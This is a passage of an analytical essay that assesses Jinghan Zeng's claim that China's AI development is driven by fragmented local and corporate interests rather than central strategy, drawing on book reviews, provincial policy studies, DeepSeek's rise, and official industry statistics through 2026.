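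A state can also gain strategically from companies that care only about profit. Zeng told Chatham House that China led in facial recognition, partly because it had fewer legal barriers. He thought other governments that valued control more than privacy might be interested in such tools. Even if the companies that built them never considered geopolitics, they could still have given Beijing better surveillance and something to export. More recently, Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo have described Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the Chinese state, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*.

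Zeng's article contains a partial reply. He links decentralized rivalry to China's economic growth, so he can accept that messy competition produces strong companies and, only as a by-product, geopolitical leverage. He also points out that foreign investors partly owned many leading Chinese internet companies, and that Chinese AI benefited from foreign technology and collaboration. Companies with such ties stood to lose from a confrontation with the United States.

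This answers people like Webb, who see a coordinated geopolitical plan. It is a weaker answer to people who worry about what China will be able to do, because a government can later decide to use leverage it gained as a by-product. The article also offers little direct evidence about China's capabilities, such as a comparison of its AI systems with American ones, although one of its main conclusions is that analysts exaggerate China's progress. It better supports Zeng's modest claim that Chinese AI was less threatening than the most alarmed analysts said.

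### The 2022 book

Zeng put the argument into a wider setting in *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*, a 125-page book. The fourth chapter, "Top-down vs Bottom-up", covers the politics of the AI plan and follows chapters on authoritarian governance and on how Beijing has turned AI into a security issue.

The book also takes up an idea from his 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, where Zeng wrote that China was gambling on a booming AI economy, a smooth social transition to the age of AI, and proof that its authoritarian and communist values were superior. Unemployment could disrupt the social transition. Zeng told Chatham House that automation might force 400 to 800 million people worldwide to change occupations by 2030, and that China might carry the heaviest burden.

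The idea of a gamble fits Zeng's account of waste, since Beijing has staked a lot on a process it only partly controls. But in the same article he said that a huge internet market, strong state power and weak public resistance made China more competitive in AI than Western democracies. That is an odd belief for someone who thinks the West worries too much about Chinese AI, and he doesn't weigh this advantage against the waste when he argues that the threat is smaller.

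Ian Forsyth, a China analyst at a consulting firm that supports the US Defense Department, found the book well researched but only partly convincing. He argues in *Book Review* that Zeng's evidence explains where China's AI policies came from but does not refute the belief that they are now national, centralized and focused on security. If Beijing has absorbed the local initiatives, their origin no longer matters much. The objection is strong because most of Zeng's evidence dates from before 2020, while the fears he wants to calm are about the future.

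Forsyth also sees a contradiction between the chapters on local politics and security, since turning AI into a security issue implies a unified central government. This is a little unfair, because Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that Beijing uses the language of security to mobilize local governments, companies and the public. National security could be one more slogan that provinces use as they like. The security chapter raises a different problem for Zeng. It describes how Beijing's security language led the United States and its allies to treat their relations with China as a security matter too. In that case, foreign alarm was partly a response to what Chinese leaders were saying, not just a mistake by analysts who hadn't read the research on local government.

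Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who reviewed the book for The China Quarterly, was more favorable. He called it a pioneering contribution and was convinced that Beijing wanted AI mainly for prosperity rather than geopolitical power. He wanted more on private companies, which hold most of the data on Chinese citizens, and noted that the central authorities have had significant difficulty getting access to those data. This suggests that companies are less obedient partners than Zeng's Chatham House remarks imply.

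Creemers mainly criticized Zeng for coming close to treating top-down and bottom-up as the only two options. Large policies in China often develop through what Creemers calls "call and response" between the center and the localities, so either side can look like the leader at any given moment. Creemers also wondered how "future-proof" Zeng's argument would be, because AI had become a top political priority only in the second half of the 2010s and digital policy in general was already becoming more centralized.

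## How the argument has fared from 2022 to 2026

In 2024, Khanal and colleagues conducted the first large test of Zeng's argument by comparing the State Council's plan with the AI policies that provinces issued after it. Between 2017 and May 2023, local governments published more than 6,000 policies that mentioned AI and more than 500 with AI in the title. The researchers collected 580 provincial documents from 2017 to 2022 and counted how often the main AI plans used certain terms.

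| Term | The 2017 plan | Provincial plans, all together |
|---|---|---|
| International competition or competitiveness | 14 | 11 |
| National security | 8 | 4 |
| Defense | 11 | 14 |

By May 2023, 24 provincial-level units had a long-term AI plan that cited the national one. Most of these plans never mention national security, and the references to defense come mainly from places with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan. Anhui gave competition with other Chinese provinces as one of its main reasons for needing an AI plan.

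This evidence about local motives is more systematic than anything in Zeng's article, and it supports the same conclusion. But provinces may have omitted security simply because they have no army or foreign ministry. Research priorities are more revealing. The State Council wanted breakthroughs in basic AI theory, but the provinces wrote mostly about applications and companies, and few had much interest in theory.

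Local governments also kept promising too much. Eight provincial-level governments planned core AI industries worth a combined 704 billion yuan by 2025, while the national target was 400 billion. Their combined target for related industries was 4.67 trillion yuan, slightly below the national target of 5 trillion.

### Which provinces moved first

Khanal and colleagues then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), a method for small numbers of cases. It scores each case between 0 and 1 on several conditions and identifies which combinations of them go with an outcome. The conditions were the strength of a province's AI companies, the strength of its universities and research institutes, its income per person, and its political weight, measured by its ties to members of the Party's Central Committee.

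Khanal and colleagues conclude that politically and economically powerful provinces act faster and adapt the national plan more to local needs. The claim about speed is doubtful. Anhui is one of four provinces that represent the fast route, but it took 623 days to issue its plan and came 18th out of 24. Later in the article, they report that provinces with more capacity generally took longer. They suggest that some provinces showed their loyalty by quickly copying the central text, while richer ones took the time to write plans that suited them.

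The copying fits Zeng's slogan politics well, and so does the city of Beijing's wait of almost six years. Khanal and colleagues think that Cai Qi, the city's party secretary, was so close to Xi that he didn't need to prove his loyalty. But this explanation has the same weakness as slogan politics, since it could fit any date.

Their study can't settle where the national plan came from. They treat the plan as a central mandate and measure how it spread to the provinces, so they couldn't have found ideas that passed from the provinces to the center. The results support Zeng's account of what provinces wanted. But three-quarters of provincial-level units responded to the mandate with their own long-term plans, which suggests that the central government had more influence than he allows in his article.

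### DeepSeek and the two halves of Zeng's claim

Zeng had accused foreign analysts of exaggerating China's progress in AI, and he looked right when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of China's officials had exaggerated it too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many people in the Party had believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI. ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment.

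In early 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that until 2026 all the company's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started. DeepSeek was not among the companies that the science ministry picked for its national team in 2017, and the Carnegie Endowment writes that China's leaders seemed surprised by its success. Its rise is strong evidence against the idea that Beijing directs Chinese AI.

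State money came after DeepSeek had already succeeded. In June 2026 the company raised about 50 billion yuan from outside its own group for the first time. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that observers had expected the government's main chip fund to lead the round, but Liang put in around 20 billion yuan himself. By October some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined a second round of nearly $16 billion, as The Information reported in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

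Liang doesn't fit Zeng's picture of companies perfectly either. He told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. That aim has little to do with following orders or with chasing subsidies or quick profits. His goal is artificial general intelligence, which would also matter most strategically if anyone reached it.

In 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Chen and Gu (2026) reported in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that it was the largest open model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Size is a poor guide to ability, though. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, estimated that America was six to nine months ahead, as Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with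 U.S. safety debate* (2026). Others told Axios that good benchmark scores did not mean China had solved its shortage of computing power.

DeepSeek strengthens Zeng's claim that companies lead because, like BYD, it shows that a company can matter strategically without direction from Beijing. It also weakens his claim that the threat is exaggerated, since it is hard to argue that outsiders greatly overrate Chinese AI when the lag is months rather than years.

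According to Axios, American officials fear that China will use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. A government can use a model for these purposes even if a private company, such as a hedge fund, built it.

### Did China meet its targets?

By official figures, China's AI industry has grown far beyond what the State Council planned. The core industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the industry minister, quoted in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the trillion yuan planned for 2030.

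The figure is much less impressive when broken down. A research institute under the industry ministry gives the same total for the whole AI industry and attributes 55 percent to applications, 38 percent to infrastructure and 7 percent to models and frameworks, according to the Henan government's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). A year earlier, AI phones, computers and connected cars had driven the growth in applications, TechNode (2025) reported. The 2017 plan counted smart vehicles as related industry. Without applications, about 540 billion yuan remains, which still beats the 2025 target but is only about half the 2030 target.

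Official figures also conflict. For 2024, the same institute counted more than 900 billion yuan, while China's internet information center counted more than 700 billion, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). For 2025, Yang (2025) reported in *Beijing's AI sector output expected to top $63 billion* that the city of Beijing expected more than 450 billion yuan. Shanghai estimated more than 550 billion, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). Together the two cities would account for more than four-fifths of the national total, leaving little for Guangdong, home of Huawei and Tencent. The cities are probably using wider definitions than the ministry.

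In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), Zhu, Geng and He, one of whom works at the national statistics bureau's research institute, acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of AI. Their proposed definition of the core industry is broad enough to include e-books, online music, films and games. To find more AI companies, they search business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "computer" and "database", and then ask government departments to confirm the results. The keywords also include "smart speakers", which a Shanghai researcher cited by Zeng had dismissed as fake AI.

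Chinese AI has grown a great deal since 2017, but these totals can't show whether the plan worked. An interviewee told Zeng in 2020 that AI had no pass line, and that still seems to be right.

### Xi's complaint about local investment

In July 2025, at a national conference on urban policy, Xi criticized the behavior Zeng had described. He attacked local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries and blamed poor coordination for duplication and waste. He also faulted officials who start ambitious projects to win promotion and then avoid responsibility when the projects fail. This account comes from *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley 2025), which relies on a report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

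Adam Bartley, who studies cyber security at RMIT University in Australia, sees the speech as part of a clampdown on local autonomy. The speech could equally show that earlier attempts at control had achieved little and that local governments had largely done as they liked, since the top leader still had to complain in public about duplication eight years after the national plan.

Beijing was also sending the opposite message. The Carnegie Endowment noted the same month that the leadership had been encouraging local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster. In August the State Council launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy and society. A mayor who wanted another AI project could easily use these instructions to justify it.

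The rhetoric about waste is stronger than the evidence that it has actually occurred. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to one Chinese region and found that its core AI companies' revenue rose 11.6 percent in 2024 while their profits fell 2.1 percent. Companies that supply computing power lost money overall. The region may have built too much, but Zhu and colleagues point to heavy earlier spending on research, which may still pay off. By December 2026 Chinese companies had developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot, which an industry ministry official presented as an achievement in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Zeng would probably see duplication, while Yang and Zhang, who think that wasteful competition made China strong in electric cars and solar power, might see the early stage of another success.

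### Has Beijing taken back control?

Bartley offers the most serious alternative to Zeng because he accepts much of what Zeng says about the early years. He argues that decentralization worked as long as Chinese companies could buy foreign technology. American export controls then cut off China's access to advanced chips, which local subsidies could not replace. From about 2022 Beijing therefore tightened its control over technologies it considered strategic, such as semiconductors, advanced computing and AI. Bartley calls the result a hybrid because local governments and companies kept their freedom in sectors where growth mattered most.

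After Bartley's essay was published, the central government told new data centers that receive state funding to use only AI chips made in China. This rule supports him better than most of his own evidence, because it is clear and a province can't easily reinterpret it to suit a project it already had in mind.

Bartley relies heavily on two central documents that call for more coordination. One of them, a plan for data centers, dates from July 2021, before the shift it is supposed to illustrate. Local governments can also repeat official calls for coordination and then ignore them. Even where Beijing has pushed hardest, it has not got the results it wanted. It aimed for China to meet 70 percent of its own demand for semiconductors by 2025, but Bartley cites estimates of about 30 percent in 2024.

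The Carnegie Endowment dates the changes differently. It places the harsh period between 2020 and late 2022, during which regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. After ChatGPT's release, with the economy in trouble, Beijing relaxed its control. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all their training data and model output were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected publicly, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were milder. Meanwhile, the planning agency gained influence over AI policy as the internet regulator lost it. Theories of fragmented authoritarianism predict this kind of bargaining, and it took place after the turn toward central control that Bartley describes.

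Both accounts can be right, since Beijing could tighten its policy on chips while relaxing its rules for chatbots. But in both cases the central government decided how much freedom to allow. That fits poorly with Zeng's argument, because he puts more weight on what Beijing is unable to do.

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*, Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick argue that fragmented authoritarianism described China well in the 1980s and 1990s but no longer fits its foreign policy under Xi. They propose "flexible authoritarianism" instead, in which the leadership sets broad goals and lets ministries, state-owned companies and even private ones pursue them as they see fit, within limits that everyone understands. Those who overstep are disciplined or replaced. When CEFC, a private Chinese company, failed to finance investments it had agreed to make in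 the Czech Republic, a state-owned company took its place.

On Taylor and Garlick's view, it hardly matters that a province cares only about its own growth, as long as its projects also serve Beijing's goals. This is a good answer to Zeng's argument from motives. But Taylor and Garlick write about foreign policy, not AI, and their theory is as hard to test as his. They argue that apparent inconsistencies in Chinese behavior are often deliberate and meant to disorient rivals. If both order and disorder count as evidence of Beijing's strategy, no observation could count against their theory.

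Some accounts give the central government more credit. Chen and Gu, writing in a state-run newspaper with an obvious reason to praise the Party, attribute China's progress, including Kimi K3, to the Party's "top-level design". The Carnegie Endowment gives a more useful account of how mobilization worked. Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the 2017 plan turned this existing system toward AI. The funds also reached inland areas that private investors had ignored. But the Carnegie Endowment also describes provinces competing to become AI hubs and companies pursuing their own interests, so its account includes much of what Zeng calls fragmentation.

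### What Zeng says now

Zeng discussed several of these developments in an interview with World Geostrategic Insights, an online publication. The interview is undated but probably took place in November 2025, since the interviewer describes the chip rule as new. Zeng called AI Plus a slogan meant to mobilize people inside China and "not a clear strategy", though he thought it helped raise awareness of AI.

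The adoption figures so far don't contradict Zeng. Chinese officials reported that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, and they again reported more than 30 percent in December 2026. The true share may have risen in between, but officials have published no evidence that AI Plus made a difference.

His explanation of the chip rule is less like his earlier work. He said the rule came mostly from Beijing's desire for self-reliance, because it sees dependence on foreign technology as a risk. He then added that Chinese companies had lobbied for the rule because they benefit from a protected market. In 2021 he had treated geopolitical influence as an "add-on" to economic goals, but here he puts strategy first and business interests second.

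Zeng gives even more attention to security in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), his article in the British Journal of Politics and International Relations. He argues that ChatGPT made Chinese leaders afraid of losing both the technological competition and ideological control at home. They responded by regulating generative AI and trying to catch up. DeepSeek's success then frightened the United States. He calls this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the other.

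Most of this is a change of emphasis. Zeng had already written in 2021 about how Beijing turns AI into a security matter, and he has not withdrawn anything he said about local governments. He still doubts that China is sure to win, and he suspects that American AI companies talk up the Chinese threat to get more support.

His view of foreign alarm seems to have changed, however. The Global Policy article attributed the alarm to analysts who misunderstood how China works, while the new one treats American anxiety as partly a response to DeepSeek's real technical success. A security dilemma doesn't require a master plan on either side, so Zeng can hold this view without giving up his account of Chinese politics. But it does change his case for cooperation, which in 2021 rested on mutual benefit. He now says that failing to cooperate would be very dangerous, and that the United States and China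 should start with AI in nuclear weapons systems and biotechnology.
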